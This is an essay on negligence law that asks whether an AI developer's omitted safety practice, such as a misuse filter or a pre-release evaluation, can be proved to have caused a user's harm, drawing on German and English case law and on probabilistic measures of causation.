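# Would following safety practice have prevented the harm? Counterfactual tests for AI developer fault

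## The question and the law it belongs to

Negligence is the part of private law that requires a person who carelessly injures someone else to pay for the injury. The injured person must show that the carelessness caused the injury. A safety practice is a precaution that a careful AI developer takes, such as testing a model before release or monitoring its use. When a developer has left one out, causation can be hard to prove because few safety practices work every time.

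Suppose a company releases a chatbot without a misuse filter, a separate program that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones. Careful developers use one. A user asks the chatbot how to make a toxic gas at home, follows the instructions and injures a neighbour. A filter stops most users who try this, but some reword the request until it gets through, and others find the same instructions elsewhere. Nobody knows whether a filter would have prevented this injury. Does the company have to pay for it?

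No court has yet decided whether an AI developer would have prevented a harm by following safety practice, though the lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may lead one to do so. Courts have often faced the same problem in cases involving doctors and employers, and they have not all resolved it the same way.

### What the neighbour has to prove

Lawyers divide a negligence claim into elements, and the claimant must establish every one of them. The list in Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, is the usual American one. Applied to the chatbot, it runs as follows:

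1. The company owed the neighbour a duty to take care.
2. The company breached that duty, because it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. The breach was a factual cause of the injury. Courts usually apply the but-for test here: would the harm have happened without the breach?
4. The breach was also a legal cause of the injury (Americans say "proximate cause"), so that the connection is not too remote or unforeseeable for a court to hold the company responsible.
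5. The neighbour suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates, such as bodily injury.

The company could contest several of these. American courts now define the duty of care broadly, and defendants seldom dispute it, but Choi notes an exception that matters for misuse: a person generally has no duty to stop third parties from harming others unless, for example, that person made the danger worse. Foreseeability is also open to dispute. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines its role in duty, breach and proximate cause, and expects developers to argue that the exact chain of events was too novel to predict, while claimants describe the risk in general terms. Abungu sides with the claimants when autonomous AI agents cause personal injury, because developers chose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

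Negligence also requires damage. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket but has not committed negligence. Similarly, a developer that omits the filter but harms no one owes no compensation, because risk alone does not count as a loss, at least on the traditional view.

The difficulty with the filter concerns factual causation. The neighbour has to prove it even if the company owed a duty, leaving out the filter breached that duty, this kind of misuse was foreseeable and the injury is serious.

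### Why proof of carelessness does not prove causation

Factual causation looks simple in many AI cases. Choi writes that when a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier, there will be little doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. Similarly, one could say that the user relied on the chatbot's instructions and might never have made the gas without them.

That reasoning wrongly links the injury to the chatbot itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains that the claimant must connect the injury to the aspect of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky, a requirement scholars call tortious-aspect causation. On the facts supposed here, the company was careless only in releasing the chatbot without a filter. So a court has to compare what happened with what would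 have happened if the company had released the same chatbot with the filter in place, in which case this user may or may not have got through.

An ordinary accident has the same structure. Someone driving at night without headlights hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, a metre in front of the car. The driver was careless and the car caused the injury. But even with the headlights on, the driver would not have seen the pedestrian any sooner, and the pedestrian would have had no time to react. If the driver had to pay anyway, careless people would become insurers of accidents that care could not have prevented.

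Some safety practices leave more doubt than a filter does about whether they would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that fails to test a model, which then gives someone physically dangerous advice. Testing does not itself block harmful output, so the claimant would have to show that it would have revealed the fault, that the developer would then have held the model back or added a safeguard, and that this change would have prevented the injury. Doubt about any of these steps weakens the claim. Choi also foresees disputes in which a developer argues that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury.

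Breach is still some evidence of causation. People adopt a filter because it tends to prevent this sort of harm, so when the filter is missing and the harm occurs, it is natural to suspect a connection. The competing rules are largely about how far a court may rely on that suspicion.

### How sure the court must be

Civil courts usually decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. The claimant wins on a disputed fact if it is more likely than not to be true, or, in Choi's terms, more than 50 percent likely. This standard suits disputes about who should bear a loss, because a mistake in either direction costs one party money and neither mistake is plainly worse than the other.

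Criminal courts in common-law countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Because the state brings the case and a conviction carries blame and possibly prison, the standard is set high to protect innocent people, even though some guilty people will go free. In Germany, even civil judges must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, with no serious practical doubt remaining, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities.

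Civil liability is also meant mainly to compensate the victim, while criminal liability is meant to punish. In a civil case, the company would pay the neighbour's medical bills and lost wages, though American courts can add punitive damages to punish the company. German criminal law does not convict companies, so a prosecutor there would have to charge an individual, such as an engineer or a manager, with negligent bodily injury or, if the neighbour had died, negligent homicide.

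These differences can decide the case of the missing filter. If the filter would have stopped most such users, the neighbour has a fair argument that it would probably have stopped this one, and "probably" is enough in an English or American civil court. A prosecutor with the same evidence would fail, because some users would still have got through, which leaves reasonable doubt about this one. The civil claim also depends heavily on how good the filter is. A filter that cut such harms from ten per million uses to six would have prevented fewer than half of them, so the neighbour would lose under the ordinary rule. In a civil case, a court can also respond to remaining doubt by ordering a company to pay part of the loss, but it has no such option when deciding whether a manager is guilty of a death.

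### Where safety practices come from

All of this assumes that a careful developer would have used the filter. A court can look to several sources for that standard, most of which are still unsettled.

The developer's own documents are an obvious place to start looking for the standard of care. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they intend to apply. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies that plaintiffs may cite internal policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of that standard. A company that promised a filter and then released the chatbot without one would find it hard to argue that the filter was unnecessary.

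Industry custom also counts, but Choi writes that following it does not protect a developer if the whole industry is too lax, and that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about them.

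Legislation has begun to fill the gap. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The first obligations took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses the act's implementation, which California was still working out in November 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

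SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), so an injured neighbour cannot sue under it. It also doesn't tell developers which filter to use. Moses (2026) found no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release in a survey of California's rules, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A separate California statute, SB 813, sets up voluntary audits, and passing one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability.

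American courts sometimes treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of breach, but that would not help the neighbour much here. If a developer violated SB 53 by never publishing a framework, the neighbour would still have to show that publishing one would have kept the user from making the gas.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act set those duties to begin in August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to comply. Regulators enforce these rules, which do not give the neighbour a claim for damages. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability but later dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), so fault-based claims are left to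 the law of each member state.

So a claimant can use these sources, with varying success, to show what care required, but none of them settles what would have happened if the developer had taken it.

### Why not drop the question of fault?

Some scholars would avoid this problem through strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. The claimant would not have to prove a breach, so the court would not have to imagine what a careful developer would have done. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, recommends strict liability partly because AI models are so opaque that claimants will struggle to connect a missing test to a particular injury.

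Ramakrishnan disagrees and defends negligence as the main basis for frontier developers' liability. One argument is that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so it would not cover the theft of a badly secured model or harm from a model that a company uses only internally. Another argument is that a useful model helps many people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that must pay for every harm may hold back capabilities that do more good than harm.

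The possibility of bankruptcy is another argument for negligence over strict liability, which Ramakrishnan illustrates with an example. A developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the company would survive.

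The bankruptcy argument depends on juries noticing the difference between the two releases, and it has little bearing on smaller harms, since a large developer can easily afford to compensate one neighbour. The point about reach is stronger. Ramakrishnan also answers Weil directly on causation by pointing out that courts have often relaxed the requirement of strict proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. But Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence is qualified. The prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models' risks, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed as well.

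### The English answer so far

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, has similarly concluded that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI. It published its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive. The existing law includes the but-for rule, under which a person is not liable for a loss unless it would have been avoided but for that person's acts or omissions (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

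The Taskforce recognised that, in practice, sometimes nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise, because the developer kept no records or the system is too opaque for anyone to reconstruct its behaviour. If the developer should have kept the records, a court may view the claimant's evidence more generously, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails as a way to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. For the neighbour, that could mean rerunning the user's requests with a filter switched on. Where proof is impossible in principle, the Taskforce pointed to exceptional cases in which English courts have accepted less than but-for causation.

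The statement's view of legal causation is less favourable to the neighbour. The Taskforce compared a developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for buyers' crimes despite knowing that some may commit them. A developer might be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer failed to prevent misuse it should have prevented. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. The missing filter could bring the neighbour's claim within these exceptions, though the Taskforce thought that the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

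If the neighbour overcomes that obstacle, the court must still decide what to do when the filter would only probably have prevented the injury. Courts and scholars have given three kinds of answer. The strictest rules impose liability only if careful conduct would have prevented the harm. A civil claimant must usually show that this is more likely than not, and a German prosecutor must show it with near certainty. Other rules hold a careless person responsible for having increased the risk, or require that person to prove that care would have made no difference. Under the loss of chance doctrine, a court treats the lost probability of escaping harm as a loss in itself and awards damages in proportion to it.

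## Choosing the careful conduct to compare with

All of these rules depend on the compliant alternative, the lawful conduct that a court imagines in place of the breach. A court usually has more than one candidate, and the choice between them can decide the case.

Puppe, a German professor of criminal law, gives an everyday example in *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law*. A man drives to work although he knows that his left indicator is broken. He stops at a junction to give way, and an inattentive driver hits his car from behind, injuring a passenger. The man broke a traffic rule, but nobody would blame him for the injury. One common explanation is that the crash would have happened even if he had taken care. Puppe points out that this depends on how he would have taken care. The crash would still have happened if he had repaired the indicator, because he would have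 been waiting at the same junction, but not if he had taken the tram.

### The drunk driver who should have slowed down

The best-known German dispute over this choice began with a 1970 case (BGHSt 24, 31). A drunk driver travelling at the speed limit of 100 km/h hit and killed a motorcyclist. There were no witnesses, and nobody could disprove the driver's claim that the motorcyclist had appeared too suddenly for even a sober driver to avoid him. Criminal courts resolve such doubts in favour of the accused, so if his conduct was compared with driving sober at the same speed, he was not guilty of negligent homicide.

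The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases, used a different comparison. It asked whether the crash would have happened if the drunk driver had driven slowly enough for his reduced ability to react. At that speed he could have avoided the motorcyclist, so the court held him responsible for the death. It reasoned that only the driver's failure in the critical situation counts, and he could not suddenly become sober then.

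Puppe objects that this lets judges manipulate the result. In Puppe's view, the comparison should be with conduct the law allowed the driver, and the law did not allow him to drive drunk at any speed. Treating slow drunk driving as if it were lawful seemed generous to him, but the court used that comparison to convict him. Imagining that he had not driven at all would not help either, because he would then be liable for every accident on the journey, even if someone ran into the back of his car while he was properly stopped.

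A later Bavarian case shows how much depends on the choice, because the court used two alternatives for the same crash and reached different results. A drunk driver was keeping up with traffic at 160 km/h when an overtaking car touched his. He skidded out of control and hit an oncoming car, and his passenger died. The court accepted that a sober driver at 160 km/h could not have controlled the car either, so it did not convict him of endangering traffic through drunkenness. But it convicted him of negligent homicide, because a drunk driver should have gone no faster than 80 km/h, and at that speed the touch would not have caused such a skid.

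Puppe would not imagine substitute conduct in such cases. She would instead remove the careless feature from the causal explanation of the accident and check whether the rest still explains it. The Bavarian crash can be explained without mentioning that the driver was drunk, so in her view his drunkenness did not cause it. This test works less well for a missing safeguard, because we can't tell whether the missing filter belongs in the explanation of the neighbour's injury without knowing whether a filter would have stopped the user.

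The BGH kept to its approach in a 2012 judgment. A drunk driver was travelling at 40 to 50 km/h one night past a bus stopped at a red light. A passenger in dark clothes got out and walked quickly into the road from behind the bus without looking. He was visible for only one second before the car hit him, in which time it would have covered 11 to 14 metres. The trial court decided that the driver's drunkenness had not caused the accident. The BGH overturned the judgment because the trial court had made the wrong comparison. It should have asked at what lower speed the driver could have allowed for his drunkenness, and whether the same injuries would have followed at that speed. The BGH thought they would probably at least have been less serious.

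El-Ghazi, in *Die rechtmäßige Alternative zur Trunkenheitsfahrt* ("The lawful alternative to drunk driving"), defends the court's method. He lists four possible breaches in such cases: drinking when one can foresee driving afterwards, driving while unfit, driving too fast for one's condition, and making a mistake just before the crash. Each has its own compliant alternative, and a court should replace only the breach it is examining. Critics who imagine a sober driver remove the drinking, which is lawful in itself, and the court had not found that this man should have expected to drive. Asking what would have happened if he had been sober is therefore no more relevant than asking what would have happened if he had stayed at home that day.

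El-Ghazi nevertheless rejects the result. He argues that the duty to slow down exists so that an impaired driver can stop within the same distance as a normal one. If a normal driver could not have avoided the pedestrian, the duty was not meant to prevent the injury, even though a slower car would have given the pedestrian more time to get out of the way. He compares this to leaving rat poison where a small child can see it. If the child climbs on a chair to reach the poison and falls off, the rule about storing poison was not meant to prevent the fall.

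This second step answers part of Puppe's complaint, because the purpose of the duty limits what anyone can gain by choosing a breach cleverly. Focusing on the breach under examination still leaves a choice of which breach to examine, and El-Ghazi himself treats that choice as a matter of convenience.

### Which filter, and which release?

An AI developer's lawyers could argue over similar choices. Suppose the missing filter is the most basic one that reasonable care allows, and it would have cut injuries from ten per million uses to six. It would have prevented only four in ten of the injuries, so the neighbour loses under the ordinary civil rule. If the court instead imagines the best filter on the market, which would have cut injuries to three per million uses, the neighbour wins because that filter would have prevented seven in ten.

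Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so the fairer comparison is with the basic filter. Comparing with the better filter would make the company pay for falling short of a standard it never had to meet. The neighbour's best reply is that reasonable care required the better filter, perhaps because the company had promised it, which returns the dispute from causation to breach.

The comparison also depends on how it treats the release date. Suppose a careful developer would have spent another month fixing the model, and the user injured the neighbour a week after the early release. One could say the delay alone would have prevented the injury, because nobody would have had the model that week. Or one could imagine the company releasing a repaired model on the early date, and ask whether the repair would have stopped the user.

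Puppe (2008), in *Die Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung und ihre Anwendung*, a two-part article on attributing harm to conduct, discusses a driver who left a town well above its 50 km/h limit. Just past the town sign, he hit and killed a cyclist who had cut in front of him. He was going 83 km/h by then, and his van was too weak to have reached that speed if he had passed the sign at 50, so obeying the limit would have prevented the collision. The Bavarian court still did not hold him responsible for the death, and Puppe agrees. Obeying a town's speed limit prevents accidents outside the town only by luck, and on another day it could bring a driver to the scene of one. Similarly, a delay that leaves the model unchanged only alters when people use it. The month of delay should therefore count only for what the developer would have done with it.

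A developer may also have skipped several practices. Suppose monitoring users' accounts for misuse would cut the ten injuries to seven, a filter would cut them to six, and both together would cut them to three because they catch different users. The answer then depends on whether the court assumes the developer had adopted one of these practices or both.

| What the developer had | What the court imagines adding | Injuries per million uses | Share prevented |
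|---|---|---|---|
| Neither practice | Filter | 10 falls to 6 | 40% |
| Neither practice | Monitoring | 10 falls to 7 | 30% |
| Neither practice | Both | 10 falls to 3 | 70% |
| Monitoring only | Filter | 7 falls to 3 | 57% |

If courts took each breach separately, a developer with neither practice would escape liability, while one that at least monitored its users would have to pay, which cannot be right. El-Ghazi examines breaches one by one, but he also says that a second breach should not leave someone better off than a person who avoided it. Courts could avoid this result by drawing on the English case *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996), in which Lord Justice Hobhouse said that claimants can succeed by proving that they would have escaped injury "if proper care had continued to be taken". He was describing failures that follow one another, so a court would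 have to extend his reasoning to safeguards that operate at the same time. That extension seems justified, provided that reasonable care required both practices.

### Practices that only inform

A filter acts directly on the user's request, while an evaluation (a test before release) only produces information. When the developer skipped an evaluation, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the untested model, the claim depends on whether the test would have found the fault, whether the developer would have changed a decision because of it, and whether that change would have prevented the injury.

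English claims over missing medical tests have failed at the first two of these steps. The Law Gazette describes a doctor who gave a full injection without a test dose first. The claim failed because the test dose would not have revealed a problem in the time available. In *Gregory v Pembrokeshire Health Authority* (1989), a hospital did not offer a pregnant woman a test of the fluid around the fetus. The judge found that she would have followed her consultant's advice and declined the test.

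The three steps can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(injury prevented) = P(fault found) × P(decision changed | fault found) × P(change works | fault found and decision changed)

Suppose the evaluation had an 80 percent chance of finding that the chatbot would explain how to make the gas. After that finding, there was a 70 percent chance that the company would have added a safeguard, and the safeguard would have had an 80 percent chance of stopping this user. The chance of all three happening is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 45 percent, so the evaluation would probably not have prevented the injury, even though each step was more likely than not. A judge who considered the steps one at a time might miss this and allow the claim. The combined probability is the better guide because the neighbour has to prove that the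 injury would not have happened.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps affect each other. A vague worry about misuse might change nothing, while a transcript of the chatbot giving correct instructions for a toxic gas could stop a release the same day. So the company's general rate of acting on test results is a poor estimate of the second factor.

### Decisions that nobody made

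The second of the three factors is the strangest because it concerns a choice that no one faced. Courts treat it differently depending on who would have made that choice.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (House of Lords, 1997) concerned what the defendant's own doctor would have done if she had attended a patient. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nursing staff called the senior registrar, Dr Horn, after two serious episodes, but neither she nor a deputy came. Half an hour after the second, his breathing failed and his heart stopped, causing severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that the failure to attend was a breach. But only inserting a tube in his airway before the final episode would have saved him, and the trial judge believed Dr Horn's testimony that she would not have done so.

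Spencer (1998) explains in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* that the family could still win if failing to insert the tube would itself have been negligent. Five medical experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three said that doing so would have been inappropriate. Under English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. The judge could not dismiss the three experts' view as unreasonable, so the family lost, and the House of Lords agreed.

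Under *Bolitho*, a developer that skipped an evaluation can't escape liability by saying that it would have ignored the results, if ignoring them would have been negligent. So if releasing the chatbot despite the finding would have been negligent, the court treats the middle factor as 1. In the example, the probability that the injury would have been avoided then rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the neighbour wins. If releasing it would have been defensible, the neighbour has to prove what the company would actually have done. The company's witnesses will naturally say that it would have gone ahead, but a published commitment to hold back any model that fails the evaluation would be good evidence against them.

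The *Bolitho* rule favours defendants when experts disagree, as they often do about AI. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, criticises the trial judge for feeling unable to choose between the experts even though he found the family's argument more logical. Judges in other kinds of case routinely make such choices. If courts adopted Choi's suggestion and judged AI developers by the customs of their profession, a developer could defend a hypothetical release by finding a few respected engineers who would have approved it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading judgment, allowed judges to reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but he expected this to be rare.

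Spencer, a barrister, proposes a different correction. If Dr Horn had examined Patrick, she might have noticed something that persuaded her to act. Nobody will ever know, because of her own breach. Spencer argues that the court should therefore assume every unknown fact would have favoured treatment. He relies on an old case in which a chimney sweep took a jewel to a jeweller, who kept the stone. When the jeweller did not produce it, the court told the jury to value it as if it were of the best quality.

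His argument applies only partly to AI, because a developer that has kept the model can still run the missing evaluation, while a doctor cannot go back and examine the child. The case for presuming the worst is strongest where the developer has deleted or altered the model, because then nobody can find out what the evaluation would have shown.

*Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons*, a 1995 Court of Appeal case, concerned a choice by someone outside the lawsuit. A company buying another retailer's business took on liabilities under old leases after its solicitors failed to warn it that the contract left it unprotected. With a proper warning, the buyer might have asked for protection, but the seller might have refused. The court required the buyer to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked, but only to show a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed.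 The size of that chance would then determine the damages.

A similar question could arise if a developer failed to warn a business that had built the chatbot into its own product. The business, a third party, would have decided whether to switch the feature off, so under *Allied Maples* a claimant who had lost money could recover something for a 40 percent chance that the business would have done so. But the case was about financial loss, and English courts have been unwilling to apply this approach to ordinary medical injuries.

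The choice can also belong to a public authority. On 2 January 2006, the roof of the ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, a town in the Bavarian Alps, collapsed under snow, killing fifteen people and seriously injuring six. Three years earlier, the town had paid an engineer €3,000 to estimate the cost of renovating the building. He was supposed to inspect the roof beams closely, but he did so only for the first beam and looked at parts of the others through a telephoto lens. He reported that the structure was in generally good condition. A close inspection would have revealed open joints and brittle glue.

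The trial court acquitted him. Two architects had told the town that the building needed closer examination, one before his report and one after it, and the town had ignored both. The court concluded that the town would have ignored him too. Another engineer, who had helped build the hall, received a suspended sentence, according to The Local's *Court orders retrial of Bad Reichenhall ice rink disaster* (2010).

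The BGH quashed the acquittal in January 2010 and ordered a new trial. The prosecution still had to prove with near certainty that a proper inspection would have prevented the deaths, and an increased risk was not enough. But the trial court had erred in its reasoning about how the town would have responded to an inspection. The architects had given only general warnings, while the engineer would have reported specific damage that pointed to danger. A full investigation would have cost at least €30,000, and the trial court had failed to consider cheaper responses, such as lowering the amount of snow allowed on the roof. On the day of the collapse, staff measured the snow load, found it below the figure they had for the maximum and decided to close the rink at 4 pm, but the roof fell at 3:55.

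The judgment is a useful guide for cases about a missing evaluation. A court should ask how people would have reacted to the particular finding the evaluation would have produced, and consider every response they might have chosen, including small ones. A developer that would never have cancelled a release might still have blocked one category of requests. The BGH also suggested that the engineer's favourable report may have given the town an excuse to do nothing. If so, the report itself was a cause of the deaths, apart from the missing inspection. The same could be true when an outside tester declares a model safe without doing the agreed tests.

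Puppe would go further and assume that a third party with a duty to act would have done so. She discusses a hospital doctor who waited from Friday to Sunday to act on a patient's signs of infection instead of telling the senior doctor. The senior doctor found out on Sunday and put off the necessary tests until Monday, when it was too late to save the patient. In 1986 the BGH held that, without further findings, it could not treat the first doctor's silence as a cause of the death, because the senior doctor might have been just as slow on Friday. Puppe replies that careless people cannot excuse themselves by pointing to someone else's carelessness, especially carelessness that never took place. She wrote in 2008 that the BGH had come to accept this view, but in the ice-rink case the court still asked what the town would actually have done.

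The court is stricter with people who decide together. In the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a company's managers had unanimously decided not to recall a harmful leather spray. None of them could avoid liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted a proposal to recall it. The same argument would probably fail for executives who jointly decided to skip an evaluation. In the ice-rink judgment, the court distinguished the leather spray case because the engineer and the town had failed one after the other.

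### The user who goes elsewhere

Even a filter that works perfectly may not prevent the injury. If one chatbot refuses, the user can try another or look for the instructions in a book. Suppose a filter would refuse 80 of every 100 users who ask how to make the gas, and 32 of those 80 would find instructions elsewhere and cause the same harm. The filter then prevents 48 injuries in 100, which is less than half, so the neighbour narrowly loses. Counting only refusals would give a figure of 80. In the calculation for an evaluation, the possibility that users find instructions elsewhere belongs in the last factor, the chance that the changed decision would have worked.

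The weight given to substitution should depend on where the user would have gone instead. If the other chatbot also lacked a filter because its developer was careless, each company could argue that the user would have got the instructions from the other, and neither would pay damages. Puppe finds the same absurdity in a case where a driver passed a stopped bus too closely and killed a child who ran out from behind it. The court acquitted the driver because the child might have run out so heedlessly that keeping the proper distance would not have helped. By the same logic, the child's heedlessness did not cause the accident either, since the driver was too close for even a careful child to have escaped. Puppe's principle that nobody may rely on another person's carelessness would prevent this result. The principle would not help the neighbour if the user could have found the instructions in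 an ordinary chemistry textbook, because publishing the textbook was not careless.

Substitution may also change the injury without preventing it. In German criminal law, it can be enough that careful conduct would have led to a milder result, as Kessler and Klewin note in *Fall des Monats* (2010), a series of case notes for students. If the user would have found only poor instructions elsewhere and made less of the gas, the filter would still have reduced the neighbour's injury.

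Rerunning the user's requests with a filter switched on shows only whether the filter would have refused them. To judge whether the user would have got the same help from another chatbot, the parties would also have to try the requests on others available at the time and look for evidence of how determined the user was. The user would probably have tried another chatbot if they had spent three evenings rewording a request, but might have given up if they had asked only once, out of anger.

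## From group risk to one victim: the arithmetic

There is often little evidence about what one user would have done, so the parties will rely instead on figures for how many injuries happen among users in general with and without a filter. The neighbour's claim concerns a single injury, and the court has to decide what it can infer about that injury from the group figures.

Call the risk of the harm without the safety practice p1, and the risk with it p0. Measuring them is hard, but suppose for now that the court knows both. There are three common ways to compare them:

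- The risk difference, p1 − p0, is the extra risk per use.
- The risk ratio, p1 / p0, is how many times higher the risk is without the practice.
- The attributable fraction, (p1 − p0) / p1, is the excess as a share of all the harms that occur without the practice.

Case A again involves the basic filter, and case B involves the better one. In case C, the filter would have left only one injury in ten million uses. Suppose reasonable care required the filter in each case.

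| Case | Injuries per million uses, no filter | With the filter | Risk difference per million | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.67 | 40% |
| B | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3.33 | 70% |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 100 | 99% |

In case B, the neighbour has already been injured, so only the ten injuries matter, and with the filter there would have been seven fewer. The company's lawyers could argue that the filter is unlikely to have made a difference because it lowers the risk by only seven in a million, but that figure includes the many harmless uses, which are irrelevant here.

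### Avoidable and inevitable victims

In *Damned Causation*, Gentry (2022) applies the same idea to medical negligence, dividing the people who suffer harm after a breach into "inevitable" victims, who would have suffered it even with proper care, and "avoidable" victims, who would not. If there are b inevitable and d avoidable victims, the chance that any one of them is avoidable is d / (b + d), which is the attributable fraction again. In case A, six of the ten injured people are inevitable victims and four are avoidable. The but-for test is met only if the neighbour is one of the four.

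Courts have often used other figures, and the choice can decide a case. In *Marcantonio v. Moen* (2007), a Maryland appeals court treated a rise in deaths from two in ten patients to five in ten as a loss of at most 30 percent, which is the risk difference. Three of the five deaths were avoidable, so the answer to the but-for question is 60 percent. The court considered and rejected that measure, though Maryland's highest court reversed the decision the following year.

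A patient can also have good prospects but a weak claim. In Gentry's example, 20 of 100 patients die without a treatment and 15 die with it. Most patients survive either way, but the treatment would have prevented only five of the 20 deaths, so each bereaved family has a one in four chance of being right that the lack of treatment caused the death.

### The doubling threshold

The attributable fraction can be rewritten as 1 − p0/p1, which is 1 minus 1 over the risk ratio. It exceeds one half exactly when the risk ratio exceeds 2. *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, a post on the defence lawyer's blog Tortini, illustrates the boundary. If researchers expect 100 cases of a disease in a group and find 200, half are excess cases, so the chance that the exposure caused any one case is 50%. With a higher ratio, the exposure more likely than not caused any given case. On this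 reasoning, the neighbour loses in case A and wins in cases B and C.

American courts have used this threshold in lawsuits over vaccines, chemicals and radiation. *Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. A federal court in California held that claimants met their burden of proof if vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people. A federal court in Texas reasoned similarly that year in *Padgett v. United States*, one of many decisions listed in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*. In 1994 the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, gave the threshold as "a relative risk greater than 2.0".

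The claimants in *Cook* needed to show a doubled risk in order to win. Tortini reports that defence lawyers quickly took up the manual's statement because it seemed to let them ask the judge to dismiss a claim if the studies found less than a doubling of risk. Not all appeals courts have agreed. In 1999 the Third Circuit rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and in 2002 the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial court in similar litigation over the Hanford nuclear site.

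Gentry argues that using the threshold to dismiss claims leads to absurd results outside medicine. According to one review of road safety research, driving 1 percent faster raises the chance of a crash by about 2 percent. On that figure, someone in a 70 mph zone doubles the risk only at 105 mph, so a jury could never find that a driver doing 90 had caused a crash by speeding. This is a good objection to dismissing a case before anyone has examined evidence from the crash itself, such as skid marks, but it has less force when the risk ratio is the only evidence available.

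### What an experiment can prove about one injury

There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish between using the threshold to win a claim and using it to defeat one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, defined a quantity meant to match the legal question. The probability of necessity is the probability that a harm would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. For a missing safety practice, it is:

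PN = P(no harm with the practice | practice missing and harm occurred)

Nobody can observe this directly, because the neighbour lived through only one version of events. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, a later paper with the same main title, worked out how far data can narrow it down. If the people with and without the practice are otherwise comparable, as in a well-run experiment on the right population, then:

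max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

The lower bound is the attributable fraction, or zero if the practice does not reduce the risk.

If a much more dangerous product has p1 = 0.10 and p0 = 0.04, the lower bound is 0.06 / 0.10, or 60 percent. The upper calculation gives 0.96 / 0.10 = 9.6, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound is 100 percent.

An example with 100 users shows why the range is so wide. Ten would be harmed without the practice and four with it. If those four are all among the ten, the practice would save the other six, or 60 percent of the ten. But the four could be entirely different people whom the practice itself harms, in which case it would save all ten. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it tests each user either with the practice or without it, not both.

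The upper bound falls below 100 percent only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 1. Injuries from chatbots are far too rare for that, so such an experiment can give a court a minimum for the probability of necessity but no useful maximum.

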